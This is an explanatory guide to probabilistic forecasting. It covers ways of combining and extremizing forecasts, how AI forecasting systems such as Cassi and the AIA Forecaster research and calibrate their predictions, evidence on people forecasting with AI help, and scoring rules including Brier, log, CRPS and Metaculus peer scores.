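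The tournament results may not fully apply to AI. Half of the questions lasted less than about three months, and Atanasov and colleagues warn that small updates may not suit fields such as drug trials, where information arrives in a few large pieces. Information about AI sometimes arrives this way too. METR's November estimate of research speed at Anthropic justified a large change in many timelines, and a change of two points would have been too small.

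### Combining several people's forecasts

Suppose three people give an event 5%, 20% and 50%. The common ways of combining them are:

| Rule | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | (5 + 20 + 50)/3 | 25% |
| Median | the middle forecast | 20% |
| Geometric mean of odds | ∛(1/19 × 1/4 × 1) = 0.236 | 19% |
| The same, extremized | 0.236^1.4 = 0.133 | 12% |

The geometric mean of odds gives the same result whether people update on shared evidence before or after combining their forecasts. Suppose three people forecast 5%, 20% and 50%, which combine to 19%. If they all learn something with a likelihood ratio of four, their forecasts become 17%, 50% and 80%, which combine to 49%. Updating the combined 19% also gives 49%. The ordinary mean gives 49% if people update first but 57% if they combine first, and only the order of the steps explains the difference. The weakness of the geometric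 mean is that one careless forecast near zero can greatly lower the result. If the 5% were 0.1%, the initial combined forecast would fall from 19% to 6%, while the median would stay at 20%.

Allard and colleagues found in 2012 that the geometric mean of odds did better in simulations. It also beat both the mean and the median in two large comparisons on real forecasts, although in one the geometric mean of the probabilities did even better. The choice hardly matters when forecasts are close together and away from 0 and 100%.

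Extremizing means pushing the combined forecast further from 50%, here by raising the odds to a power. It makes sense when people know different things. If three people each start at even odds and each see a different piece of evidence with a likelihood ratio of three, they all say 75%, so the average is 75%. But someone who had seen all three pieces would have odds of 27 to 1, or 96%. The right forecast would be 75% if all three had seen the same piece, and 90% if two had seen the same piece and the third a different one.

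Shared information therefore reduces the gain from combining forecasts as well as the case for extremizing. AI forecasters share a lot of it, since they read the same METR charts and often start from a baseline printed in the question. (Repeated runs of one language model probably overlap even more.)

In 2021, Neyman and Roughgarden derived a power for extremizing of about 1.4 for three forecasters and 1.7 for a large group. It worked well on past Metaculus questions, but this may be partly because the site's forecasters were underconfident in its early years. As they improved, extremizing had less to correct.

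For rare events there is a worse problem, because pushing away from 50% assumes that an uninformed person would say 50%. If the base rate is 10%, the group's 19% means that their evidence points up, and extremizing should raise the forecast. The adjusted rule is:

combined odds = base odds × (geometric mean of odds ÷ base odds)^1.4

This gives 24%, compared with 12% from the simple version. Anyone who extremizes a forecast about an unprecedented AI milestone relies on a base rate, even if they haven't chosen one.

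*Skew-Adjusted Extremized-Mean* (2016) uses how lopsided the forecasts are to detect a minority that may know something the majority doesn't. Its method predicted better than the alternatives on a large set of geopolitical and general-knowledge questions. Favoring forecasters with good records also helps. Atanasov and colleagues cite studies in which weighting forecasters by past accuracy let polls beat prediction markets, and in which small groups of proven forecasters beat larger, less selective ones.

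If forecasters who can talk to each other give 5%, 20% and 50%, the first step is to ask the person at 50% why. Mayland expected the rest of FRI's panel to give more weight to Hassabis's remark, and realised that some of them might never have seen it. No averaging formula could have fixed that, but sending them the remark and asking for their forecasts again would have.

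## Using AI tools to research a forecast

Much of a forecaster's work is looking things up, counting past cases and doing arithmetic. An AI forecaster, which is a language model inside a program called a scaffold, can do all of this in minutes. The scaffold runs the model's searches, has it forecast several times and adjusts the result.

Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* describes a trial from summer 2026. Some philanthropists had started a project to end respiratory infections, so the blog's author, Scott Alexander, asked the AI forecaster FutureSearch how likely it was that Americans would catch half as many colds by 2040. It took five minutes, cost $8, and gave an answer of 7% with 212 sources. A second AI forecaster, Preseen, gave 8.8%, and a human superforecaster gave 5 to 10%, depending on how she read an ambiguity in the wording. Nobody can check these answers until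 2040. AI forecasters often run on similar models, so their agreement is only weak evidence that they are right.

A full workflow has eight steps, although most systems skip some of them:

| Step | What goes in | What comes out |
|---|---|---|
| Parse the question | Question, resolution criteria, today's date | What counts as a Yes, and who decides |
| Generate sub-questions | The parsed question | Smaller questions and search queries |
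| Search in rounds | The queries | Dated facts with links, and further queries |
| Compute base rates | Past cases | A starting probability |
| Forecast several times | Everything so far | Separate probabilities, each with reasons |
| Reconcile disagreements | Those forecasts and reasons | One probability |
| Recalibrate | That probability and a record of past forecasts | An adjusted probability |
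| Human check | The forecast, reasons and links | A final forecast, or a step to redo |

Cassi is among the most accurate systems on ForecastBench, the Forecasting Research Institute's benchmark for AI forecasters. *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*, by Bastani, Kučinskas and Reynolds, describes its pipeline. Cassi generates sub-questions and search queries, retrieves pages through the search service Tavily, and filters them for relevance and recency. Several models (OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 in that version) then make forecasts, and another model analyses their reasoning and produces the final number. If the question comes from a prediction platform and Cassi's forecast is far from the platform's price, a model reviews the forecast and may change it. The institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that by July 2026 the design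 was much the same, with better handling of information and data sources.

xAI did much less and tied with Cassi when Bastani and colleagues wrote. It gave an early version of its Grok 4.20 model the question, search tools and a way to run code, then averaged eight forecasts. The two systems used different models, so the tie doesn't prove that Cassi's extra steps are useless, but it does make the simple version a sensible place to start.

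A laboratory at the hedge fund Bridgewater built the AIA Forecaster. Ten copies of a model research each question separately, a supervisor model looks into their disagreements, and a formula adjusts the result. *AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025) reports tests of these parts one at a time, so it provides the best evidence on what each step contributes.

### Reading the question

Metaculus enters plain bots in its own tournaments, all with the same prompt, which it has published. The model gets the question, its background and criteria, a news summary and the date. Before answering, it has to write down how much time is left, what would happen if nothing changed, one scenario that leads to No and one that leads to Yes. The prompt also includes a reminder that good forecasters favour the status quo "since the world changes slowly most of the time".

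That reminder is risky for questions about AI, for the same reason that base rates from slow decades are. One bot maker did the opposite and told the model to assume that 2026 would be more chaotic than the previous two decades. This example comes from *Strategy Advice from AI Forecasting Bot Makers*, which collects answers from 37 entrants in Metaculus's spring 2026 tournament.

Repeating a forecast won't help if the model misreads the question. Another entrant found that all the supposedly independent forecasters in the bot had made the same silly assumption about the resolution criteria. It is worth having the model explain the criteria, and reading the explanation, before it starts to search.

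The sub-questions can leave out something important. For the self-driving car question, a model would probably include how many trips Waymo provides, how large the whole market is and what regulators are planning, but it might omit how many cars somebody would have to build.

### Searching in rounds

The simplest scaffolds write all their search queries at once and give the model the results. *One Shot Is Not Enough* describes how this approach failed on a question about certiorari grants (a court's decisions to hear appeals) between February 24 and May 1. A good forecaster would go to the official source, find one PDF per court term, and work backwards until the seasonal pattern was clear. With no grants so far, that pattern suggests a probability of perhaps 10 to 15%. The bot couldn't follow a link to a second page or read a PDF, so it never found the pattern.

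In agentic search, the model reads the first results before deciding what to look for next. Alur and colleagues compared the two methods on 498 ForecastBench questions, using two commercial search services that they didn't name:

| Search method | Brier score |
|---|---|
| No search | 0.1230 |
| Service B, three queries written in advance | 0.1217 |
| Service B, agentic | 0.1182 |
| Service A, three queries written in advance | 0.1174 |
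| Service A, agentic | 0.1140 |

Agentic search did better with both services. The worst method was hardly better than no search, which may explain why some earlier studies found no benefit from searching. The choice of service mattered about as much as the method here, but *FutureEval Spring Results*, which covers the same Metaculus tournament, reports no notable difference between search providers. Tournament scores are noisy, so a gap as small as 0.004 could easily fail to show up in them.

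A search can also find a market price, which sums up a lot of other people's research. On 76 questions from prediction platforms, Alur and colleagues got these scores:

| What the forecast used | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Model alone | 0.116 |
| Model and price | 0.103 |
| Price alone | 0.096 |
| Model and agentic search | 0.085 |
| Model, agentic search and price | 0.075 |

Without search, the model would have scored better by copying the price than by adjusting it. This makes it hard to judge a system that sees prices. Cassi's review step improves its score by nearly 0.01, but this gain may mostly reflect the accuracy of the price. Dominus (2026) calculated in *The Copier Line* that, after allowing for the number of tests, none of the 527 forecasters on ForecastBench had clearly beaten the price they were given, although a version of Cassi came close.

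An AI forecast can add information to the market price even when it is less accurate. On a harder set of 1,610 questions, the AIA Forecaster scored 0.126 and the market price scored 0.111 (lower is better). A mix with about one-third of the weight on the AI scored 0.106. The AI forecast is more useful as a second opinion if the model makes it before seeing the market price.

### Computing base rates

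One entrant in the spring tournament called base rates the "single biggest lever". Its bot chose a reference class for each type of question and calculated a base rate before giving the model any news. The model could adjust that figure, but only up to a fixed limit. The limit protects against confident errors, but it would also have kept the bot from adjusting enough for something like METR's November estimate.

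Models also make arithmetic mistakes that are easy to miss. Alur and colleagues give an example in which o3 forecast whether the swimmer César Cielo would still hold the 50-metre freestyle world record a month later. The record had stood for 14 years, so o3 estimated a chance of about 0.13% a week that it would be broken, and a better than 99% chance that it would survive any given week. It then lowered its forecast to 97% to allow for unknown risks. But the question covered about four weeks, so the base rate for the record surviving the whole period was about 99.4%.

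Alur and colleagues present this as excessive hedging, but some caution was reasonable because the Paris Olympics fell within that month and swimmers tend to break records at major meets. To catch mistakes of this kind, a forecaster can ask the model for the list of cases, the number of successes and the length of each trial, as well as the percentage.

### Forecasting several times

The same model can give quite different answers to the same question, because it finds different pages and because its output is partly random. Averaging removes some of that noise:

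average Brier score of the runs = Brier score of their mean + variance of the runs

In Alur and colleagues' test, a single run scored 0.1182 and the mean of ten scored 0.1140. The difference, 0.0042, is the variance of the runs, so a typical run was about 6.5 percentage points (√0.0042) from the mean. Most of the benefit of averaging came from the first five runs. The median did about as well as the mean.

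Averaging can't remove errors that all the runs share. If each forecast's error has variance σ² and any two errors have a correlation of ρ, the error of an average of n forecasts has a variance of:

σ² × (ρ + (1 − ρ)/n)

If each run of a model has error variance σ² and the errors of repeated runs correlate at 0.8, averaging even a thousand runs can't bring the variance below 0.8σ². Averaging two equally good models whose errors correlate at 0.5 brings it down to 0.75σ². *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), a survey of the research, similarly notes that a weaker forecaster with unrelated errors can add more than a stronger one that duplicates the others' errors.

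Adding bots to a team helps only up to a point. Metaculus combined the best bots from its spring tournament into teams of different sizes. Teams of two to ten scored somewhat better than the top bot alone, though the differences were noisy, and teams of 30 or more did clearly worse than the small teams.

### Reconciling disagreements

It seems natural to show all the forecasts to another model and ask for a verdict. Alur and colleagues found that this was worse than taking the average:

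| How the system combined ten forecasts | Brier score |
|---|---|
| A model picks the best one | 0.1191 |
| A model reads them all and writes a new one | 0.1168 |
| Simple mean | 0.1140 |
| A model finds the disagreements and searches for answers | 0.1125 |

The models in the first two versions gave too much weight to outliers. In the last version, the supervisor looks for specific disagreements, such as two different base rates for the same event, and runs new searches to settle them. The system uses the supervisor's correction if the supervisor reports high confidence in it, and otherwise keeps the mean. This improves on the mean by only 0.0015, so it matters much less than good search.

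Models can also review one another's work. Schneider and Schramm (2025), in *The Wisdom of Deliberating AI Crowds*, showed GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each other's forecasts on 202 Metaculus questions and let them revise. When the three had the same information, their combined error fell by about 4% (p = 0.017) on log loss, which penalizes confident mistakes more than the Brier score does. Three copies of one model got no benefit. The 4% is tentative because the researchers tested four set-ups without correcting for multiple comparisons.

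### Platt scaling

Alur and colleagues found that models hedge, giving 60% where the evidence justifies 85%. Platt scaling corrects this with a formula. In its simplest version, where p is the original forecast and a is a number above zero:

adjusted forecast = p^a ÷ (p^a + (1 − p)^a)

When a is above 1, this is the same as extremizing, and when a is below 1, it moves forecasts towards 50%. The AIA Forecaster uses a = √3 (about 1.73), which turns a 70% forecast into 81%.

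Scaling with a = √3 improved the score from 0.1140 to 0.1076, more than the supervisor did. That value comes from Neyman and Roughgarden's work on combining forecasts. When Alur and colleagues instead fitted the parameter to a different set of questions, the score was 0.1104, so nearly half of the gain disappeared. A correction fitted to political questions may not suit questions about AI benchmarks.

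Scaling also makes wrong forecasts worse. A 40% forecast becomes 33%, and if the event happens, the Brier score rises from 0.36 to 0.45.

Newer models may not need the correction. Recalibration improved the Brier scores of Metaculus bots from early 2025 by 0.016 on yes/no questions. But Cassi doesn't recalibrate, because its makers find that current models are already well calibrated. In the spring 2026 tournament, several entrants tried extremizing and gave it up, and one blamed a poor result on switching to Claude Opus 4.6, which turned out to be overconfident. An overconfident model needs a value of a below 1. Finding out whether a system needs correction requires keeping a record of its forecasts and comparing them with what happened.

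### How well the AIA Forecaster did

With all its steps, the AIA Forecaster scored 0.108 on the 498 ForecastBench questions, compared with 0.111 for the median superforecaster forecast. The difference isn't statistically significant (p = 0.15). The order stays the same when the superforecasters' forecasts are also scaled, using the exponent that gives them the best score.

This was a backtest, so the answers were already known when the system made its forecasts, and information about them could have leaked into its searches. Alur and colleagues therefore also ran a live test on prediction markets in August 2025. On the 64 markets that had closed by August 26, the system scored 0.100 and the market price scored 0.111. Without search, the system scored 0.361, worse than answering 50% every time. The live test rules out leakage, but 64 questions are too few to show whether the system or the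 market is more accurate, and all of them closed within days.

### What successful bot makers do

According to *FutureEval Forecasting Bot-Maker Survey* (grace_mclain, 2026), 39 developers responded to Metaculus's survey after its fall 2025 bot tournament, including 29 prize winners. In earlier tournaments, the choice of model had mattered most, and simple bots with the newest models reached the top five. By fall 2025, 34 of the 39 respondents used a frontier model, and differences between scaffolds mattered more than before.

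Astral Codex Ten cites Metaculus's estimate that a good scaffold improves forecasts as much as nine months of model progress. The top five bots beat plain versions by 5 to 11 points per question on Metaculus's peer score, while new models were adding about 0.9 points a month, so the bots' advantage equals roughly six to twelve months of progress. Choosing the top five after seeing the results favours lucky bots, so the estimate is probably too high.

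The best plain bot came 2nd of 96 in the second quarter of 2025, 14th of 134 that fall and 18th of 173 in spring 2026. The drop from 14th to 18th reflects the larger field, since both places are about a tenth of the way down the table.

The surveys also show which features go with high scores. *What AI Forecasting Strategy Works Best* gives the spring results for about 42 bots, and they barely resemble the fall ones:

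| Feature | Correlation with score, fall 2025 | Spring 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Number of research sources | 0.42 (39 bots) | 0.19 |
| Explicit base rates | 0.38 (winners only) | 0.02 |
| Caps on extreme forecasts | 0.48 (winners only) | −0.03 |
| Hours spent on development | 0.08 | 0.32 |
| Averaging several forecasts | not comparable | −0.19 |
| Extremizing | not comparable | −0.30 |

None of these figures shows that a feature causes better forecasts. A developer with more time and money may use more sources and also fix more bugs. The samples are small, and the two surveys measured success differently. Four of the 33 features in the spring survey had p-values below 0.05, when chance alone would produce one or two. None remained significant after correction for the number of tests. The strongest correlation, 0.42, was for using GPT-5.4 to make the final forecast.

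The negative figure for averaging shouldn't outweigh Alur and colleagues' direct test, which changed only that step. Caps haven't been tested this way, but a bot that never goes above 98% loses little when it is right and avoids a very bad score when it has misread the question.

Extra complexity can also do harm. One entrant came 20th in the fall with a simple bot, then added extremizing, blending with the crowd's forecast, more searches and a rule against forecasting without enough research. The bot dropped to about 63rd. The entrant advised adding one thing at a time and measuring its effect.

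### People working with AI

The largest experiment on people forecasting with AI assistance used GPT-4-Turbo, which is now an old model. In *AI-Augmented Predictions* (Schoenegger, Park and colleagues, 2024), 991 people answered six forecasting questions. One group could consult GPT-4-Turbo instructed to reason like a superforecaster. Another could consult the same model instructed to be overconfident and neglect base rates. The control group had a weaker model that gave no forecasts.

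Forecasters who used either GPT-4-Turbo assistant were 24 to 28% more accurate than the control group. Surprisingly, even the deliberately biased assistant helped, and the study doesn't show why. Talking through a question may help even if the advice is bad, or the biased assistant may still have supplied useful facts. One unusual question affected the results a lot. Without it, the improvement was 41% with the good assistant and 29% with the biased one. The study had many participants but only six questions, so it is weak evidence about forecasting in general.

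More recent results are less encouraging. Ming (2026), in *Human Capital, Not Model Benchmarks, Predicts Hybrid Intelligence in Forecasting*, ran a pilot with teams of three on 30 Polymarket questions and sorted the people with AI access by how they had used it:

| Group | People | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 35 | 0.147 |
| Mostly adopted the AI's answer | 24 | 0.104 |
| Used the AI to check a guess they already had | 9 | 0.317 |
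| Went back and forth, challenging it | 9 | 0.038 |
| AI alone (average of four models) | – | 0.055 |

The 42 people with AI had an average score of about 0.136, slightly better than people without it and much worse than the AI alone. Those who used it to confirm a guess did worse than a coin flip. The nine who challenged the model nearly matched the market's score of 0.035. They also rated higher on curiosity, intellectual humility and seeing other people's perspectives.

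Ming calls the results preliminary. Nobody assigned people to a style, so the study can't show that copying the best nine would help. Teammates also worked on the same questions, so the nine people's results aren't fully independent.

The practical risk in using an AI forecaster is looking for confirmation of an existing view. One precaution is to write down a forecast first, then ask the model for the strongest evidence against it. People also reject answers they dislike. Alexander asked two AI forecasters how likely a US–China treaty to slow down AI was, a cause his movement supports, and got 1% and 2.2%. He decided that the question was too unlike the ones they are tested on. That is a fair objection to a forecast about an unusual event, but he admitted that he had rejected the AI forecasters the first time their answers seriously conflicted with his views. Deciding in advance which kinds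 of question to trust a system with would make it harder to reject a forecast because it is unwelcome.

### Common errors and how to catch them

- Reading an open question as settled. A model may find an article about a product launch in January and count it towards a question that opened in February. One entrant lost 90 points because the bot didn't know that Metaculus questions assume the event hasn't happened yet. Give the model the opening date and today's date, and open the source yourself whenever the forecast is above 95% or below 5%.
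- Using the wrong units. One such bug cost a bot 80 points on a single question. In AI forecasting, it is easy to confuse annualised revenue with revenue for the year, or a 50% time horizon with an 80% one. Have the model state the latest value in the units of the question, then divide the forecast by it. If the ratio is 12 or 1,000, somebody has probably mixed up months and years or millions and billions.
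- Relying on stale news. An entrant who reviewed a bot's mistakes found that many came from missing the latest value. Ask when each important number was measured, not when the article appeared, and check the source that will settle the question.
- Inventing sources. Nobody will open 212 links, so ask which three facts changed the forecast most and find them on the linked pages. If one isn't there, remove it and run the forecast again.
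- Failing silently. One bot used up its daily budget in about four questions and then answered 50% to everything. Keep a log of failed runs, and treat an exact 50% as an error until you have checked it.

The last problem arises when many people rely on the same model, and individual users can't see it. *Human-AI Collaboration for Estimating Scientific Replicability* (2026) cites research by Fügener and colleagues in which AI advice improved individual accuracy but could reduce the crowd's accuracy. Schoenegger and colleagues looked for the same effect and didn't consistently find it.

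Suppose, for example, that 100 people make forecasts with independent errors of about 20 percentage points. Their average is off by only about 2 points, because the errors mostly cancel. Now each person moves their forecast halfway towards a model's forecast that is off by 10 points. The typical individual error falls from 20 points to 11, but the error of the average rises from 2 points to 5, because everyone now shares part of the model's error.

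Groups can avoid this by collecting everyone's forecast before anyone consults a model, then adding the model's forecast as one more opinion. If people have already used AI, they should say which model, so that the group doesn't count ten forecasts based on the same model as independent opinions.

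## Scoring forecasts

Forecasts can be scored once their questions resolve, but some scoring rules reward forecasters for exaggerating. Even with a good rule, scores depend mostly on luck until many questions have resolved.

### Why honesty should get the best score

A scoring rule is proper if forecasters get their best expected score by stating exactly what they believe. The most obvious rule, which scores forecasters by the probability they gave to whatever happened, isn't proper. Under this rule, an 80% forecast earns 0.8 if the event happens and 0.2 if it doesn't. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* applies it to rolling a six with a fair die. An honest forecast of 17% earns 0.72 on average, but a forecast of 5% earns 0.80, and 0% would earn 0.83.

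The Brier score doesn't have this problem, and the proof is short. Suppose a forecaster believes the probability is p but states q. The Brier score is (1 − q)² if the event happens and q² if it doesn't, so the forecaster expects:

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p − 2pq + q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p)

The last term doesn't depend on q. The term before it is zero when q = p and positive otherwise, so stating p gives the lowest (best) expected score. Exaggerating by 20 percentage points adds 0.2² = 0.04 to the expected score, whatever the true belief.

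A small change to a proper score can make it improper. ForecastBench reports its results on a 0–100 scale, which the Forecasting Research Institute's *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret* calls the Brier Index. It is 100 × (1 − √Brier score). On a single question, this equals 100 times the probability given to the actual outcome, which is the bad rule from the die example. A reader pointed this out, and the institute agreed that calling the index proper was a technical error. The index still ranks forecasters in the same order as the average Brier score, because a lower average always gives a higher index.

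### The log score

The main alternative to the Brier score is the logarithmic score:

log score = ln(probability given to what happened)

A perfect forecast scores 0, and everything else is negative. The log score is also proper, but it punishes confident mistakes much more harshly:

| Forecast for an event that happens | Brier score (lower is better) | Log score (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
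| 50% | 0.25 | −0.69 |
| 20% | 0.64 | −1.61 |
| 5% | 0.90 | −3.00 |
| 1% | 0.98 | −4.61 |
| 0.1% | 1.00 | −6.91 |

If an event happens, a forecaster who gave it a 0.1% chance does only slightly worse on the Brier score than one who gave it 5%, but gets more than twice the penalty on the log score.

This difference matters most for rare events. Saying 0.1% when the true chance is 1% raises the expected Brier score by 0.00008, less than a hundredth of the increase from saying 60% when the true chance is 50%. With the log score, the expected penalty for the first mistake is about two-thirds of that for the second. Metaculus chose log scores because one of its main goals is to forecast unlikely events with serious consequences.

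Sempere's example of a catastrophe with a 2% chance each year shows how the Brier and log scores differ on rare events. Over 50 years with one catastrophe, the Brier score barely separated a forecaster who always said 0% from one who correctly said 2%. On the log score, the 0% forecaster gets minus infinity. If that forecast is raised to 0.1%, the lowest Metaculus accepts, the forecaster's average log score is −0.139, still clearly worse than the 2% forecaster's −0.098.

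The drawback is that one misread question can ruin a good record. Someone who says 99% instead of 95% gains 0.04 each time they are right and loses 1.6 each time they are wrong, so they need to be right 39 times to make up for one error. If the resolution criteria are vague, few forecasts deserve 99%.

### Splitting the Brier score

An average Brier score doesn't show why a forecaster did well or badly. In 1973 the meteorologist Allan Murphy split it into three parts:

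Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty

To calculate them, put all the forecasts of 10% in one group, all the forecasts of 20% in another, and so on. Then:

- Reliability is the average of (forecast − how often the events in that group happened)². It measures miscalibration, so despite the name, lower is better.
- Resolution is the average of (how often the events in that group happened − how often events happened overall)². It measures how well the forecaster separated likely events from unlikely ones, so higher is better.
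- Uncertainty is b(1 − b), where b is how often events happened overall. It depends only on the questions.

Both averages count each group in proportion to its size. Here is a made-up record of 100 questions, of which 40 resolved Yes:

| Forecast | Questions | Resolved Yes | Reliability | Resolution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 50 | 10 (20%) | 0.5 × 0.1² = 0.0050 | 0.5 × 0.2² = 0.0200 |
| 40% | 25 | 10 (40%) | 0 | 0 |
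| 90% | 25 | 20 (80%) | 0.25 × 0.1² = 0.0025 | 0.25 × 0.4² = 0.0400 |
| Total | 100 | 40 (40%) | 0.0075 | 0.0600 |

Uncertainty is 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24, so the Brier score is 0.0075 − 0.06 + 0.24 = 0.1875.

Someone who says 40% on all 100 questions is well calibrated but useless, like the rain forecaster who says 30% every morning. Reliability and resolution are both 0, so the Brier score is 0.24, which is worse than the overconfident forecaster's.

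The split also shows how much recalibration can improve a score. If the first forecaster had said 20% and 80% instead of 10% and 90%, the score would have improved only from 0.1875 to 0.18. Any larger gain has to come from better resolution, which requires better information or better judgment.

Small groups of forecasts make reliability look worse than it is. Among 25 events that each have a 40% chance, the share that happens will typically differ from 40% by about 10 percentage points through luck alone. So a calibration chart with five questions at each point is very weak evidence of how well calibrated the forecaster is.

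### Scores for numbers and dates

Many AI questions ask for a benchmark score, a revenue figure or a date, and the answer is a distribution. The usual extension of the Brier score is the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS). For every possible threshold x, take the forecast probability that the result will be at or below x, and score it as a yes/no question. Then add up the scores across all thresholds:

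CRPS = ∫ (F(x) − 1[y ≤ x])² dx

F(x) is the forecast probability of a result no higher than x, y is the actual result, and 1[y ≤ x] equals 1 if y is no higher than x and 0 otherwise. A lower CRPS is better. If someone forecasts a single number with no uncertainty, the CRPS is the distance between that number and y.

The 2025 OSWorld question makes a good example, since the median forecast was 60% and the corrected result was 72.6%. The table shows how some forecasts centred on 60% would have scored, and how they would have done if the result had been 62%:

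| Forecast | CRPS if the result is 62% | CRPS if the result is 72.6% |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly 60% | 2.0 | 12.6 |
| Bell curve, standard deviation 2 points | 1.2 | 11.5 |
| Bell curve, standard deviation 8 points | 2.1 | 8.5 |
| Bell curve, standard deviation 15 points | 3.6 | 7.5 |

A narrow probability curve scores better than a wide one only when the middle of the forecast is close to the actual outcome. Forecasters score best on average when they make the curve as wide as their real uncertainty.

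CRPS is in the units of the question, so an error of 10 billion dollars and an error of 10 percentage points shouldn't be averaged together. For quantities that grow by doubling, scoring the logarithm makes more sense. On that scale, the AI Digest survey's median revenue forecast of $16 billion was 0.93 doublings below the actual $30.4 billion.

If forecasters give only a low and a high value, the interval score does a similar job. For an interval from l to u that should contain the result with probability 1 − α:

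interval score = (u − l) + (2/α) × (distance by which the result falls outside the interval)

Cotra's 20th and 80th percentiles for METR's longest time horizon in 2026 were 15 and 40 hours, which form a 60% interval. α is therefore 0.4, and each hour outside the interval adds a 5-point penalty. The wider range worked out earlier was 10 to 51 hours. If the record at the end of the year is 40 hours, Cotra's interval scores 25 and the wider one scores 41. If the record is 60 hours, Cotra's scores 25 + 5 × 20 = 125 and the wider one scores 41 + 5 × 9 = 86.

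For numerical questions, Metaculus instead uses the logarithm of the forecast's probability density (the height of its curve) at the result. Unlike CRPS, this rule gives no credit for probability placed close to the result, so a forecaster whose curve has a tall peak just beside the result can score worse than one with a flat curve. Metaculus adds a small uniform distribution to every forecast to prevent extreme scores.

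### When people answer different questions

A forecaster who averages a Brier score of 0.05 may simply have answered easier questions than one who averages 0.19. If 5% of the events in a set of questions happen, anyone who forecasts 5% every time averages 0.0475 without knowing anything else.

Metaculus has two answers to this, both based on the log score. Its baseline score compares a forecast with giving every outcome the same probability. For yes/no questions:

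baseline score = 100 × (log₂(probability given to what happened) + 1)

A forecast of 50% scores 0. An 80% forecast scores +68 if the event happens and −132 if it doesn't, and a 5% forecast for an event that happens scores −332. The scores are easy to understand, but they only partly correct for question difficulty, because 50% is much easier to beat on some questions than on others. Forecasters can also get a high total by answering many easy questions.

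The peer score compares a forecast with everyone else's on the same question:

peer score = 100 × (ln(own probability) − average of ln(others' probabilities))

Suppose three people give 5%, 20% and 50% to an event that happens. Their peer scores are −184.4, +23.5 and +160.9, which add up to zero, as peer scores on a question always do. If they had all given the same probability, each would have scored zero, however surprising the outcome. But a peer score depends on who else made a forecast, so a +10 against hobbyists' bots does not show the same skill as a +10 against professional forecasters.

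Timing complicates both scores. Metaculus scores each forecast for as long as it stands and averages over the question's planned life, counting zero for any time before the first forecast. It also counts zero for the time after an early resolution, which lowers the average of someone who was right, because a question like "Will this happen by 2030?" can resolve Yes early but can't resolve No until the deadline. Without those zeros, forecasters could gain by saying 99% at the start and dropping to an honest number later.

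When a question resolves early, Metaculus counts a score of zero for the time left until the scheduled close. It gives the example of an employee with a 20% chance of being fired this week and, failing that, a 5% chance of being fired at the end of the year. The honest forecast is 24% this week and 5% afterwards. Without the zeros, this forecast earns an average baseline score of +36, while forecasting 99% this week and 5% afterwards earns +68. With the zeros, the honest forecast earns +56 and the exaggerated one earns +48. Many questions about AI milestones also resolve early if the event happens, so anyone scoring their own forecasts on them needs the same rule.

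### Adjusting for difficulty

ForecastBench, whose AI forecasters and superforecasters mostly answered different questions, estimates how hard each question was and subtracts that from the Brier score. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?*, the difficulty of a question from a prediction platform is the Brier score of the platform's own forecast. For questions generated from datasets, which have no market price, it fits a statistical model:

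Brier score = forecaster's effect + question's effect + noise

A question's difficulty affects a forecaster's score, and subtracting the market's score on the same questions adjusts for this. If one forecaster scores 0.10 on questions where the market scored 0.05, and another scores 0.20 where the market scored 0.18, their adjusted scores are +0.05 and +0.02. Lower scores are better, so the second forecaster did better even though their raw score was twice as high.

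The Forecasting Research Institute tested the method on simulated forecasters whose true skill it knew. Dominus reports that rankings by the adjusted score had a 0.91 correlation with the true ranking, compared with 0.81 for the peer score and 0.64 for the plain Brier score. The adjustment is a big improvement, but it relies on assumptions that a simulation can't fully check.

The adjusted score assumes that a forecaster's advantage over the market is the same on easy and hard questions, but Dominus found that it isn't. When the market's Brier score rises by 0.10, the average forecaster's rises by only about 0.067, so harder questions make people look better relative to the market. This barely affects the superforecasters. Correcting for their mix of questions changes their adjusted score only from −0.0173 to −0.0179, where a score below zero is better than the market. The adjusted score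 also assumes that market prices are equally good from year to year. If traders have improved since the superforecasters made their forecasts in July 2024, later forecasters have to forecast better to get the same adjusted score.

Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* objects that the comparison is extrapolated rather than head-to-head. The objection is right, although Good Judgment has an interest in the outcome because it sells superforecasters' predictions. The adjustment is the best available substitute for giving everyone the same questions at the same time, but it is not equivalent.

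The published index can also mislead people who follow it over time. Dominus shows that the superforecasters' Brier Index fell from 80.3 in April 2026 to 75.6 in August, although their forecasts and adjusted score stayed the same. ForecastBench adds the average difficulty of all its market questions back in before converting to the index, and that average had risen by 37%.

### How many questions a comparison needs

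When two forecasters have answered the same questions, the best comparison is to subtract one Brier score from the other on each question and average the differences. This removes most of the effect of difficulty. If the differences have a standard deviation of s, the number of independent questions needed for an average gap of d to reach the usual threshold of statistical significance is:

n = (1.96 × s/d)²

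With s = 0.15 and d = 0.02, that is 14.7² = 216 questions. But with that many questions, if the true gap is 0.02, the measured gap will fall below the threshold by chance about half the time. An 80% chance of detecting the gap requires about 440 questions.

The standard deviation of the per-question difference in scores is smaller when two forecasters mostly agree. Dominus's confidence interval for the superforecasters' advantage over the market, based on 57 questions, implies a standard deviation of about 0.065. The superforecasters had seen an earlier market price, which probably kept many of their forecasts close to it. With that standard deviation, a gap of 0.02 reaches significance with about 41 questions.

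These calculations assume that the questions are independent, and AI questions often aren't. If a new training method works better than expected, it can raise benchmark scores, time horizons and revenue in the same year. When every pair of score differences has a correlation of ρ, n questions are worth only:

effective number = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Even with ρ as low as 0.05, 216 questions provide only about as much information as 18 independent ones. Adding more questions helps little, because the effective number cannot exceed 1/ρ, or 20.

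The correlation depends on why the forecasters disagree. Suppose one expects fast AI progress and the other slow. If progress is fast, the first will win on nearly every question, and 40 questions amount to little more than one bet on the speed of AI. The questions test skill better when the two forecasters share a general outlook but differ in how carefully they research each question. Metaculus gives lower weights to highly correlated questions in its tournaments. Spreading questions over several years and over topics with different causes, such as chip exports, court cases and benchmarks, also helps reduce the correlation.

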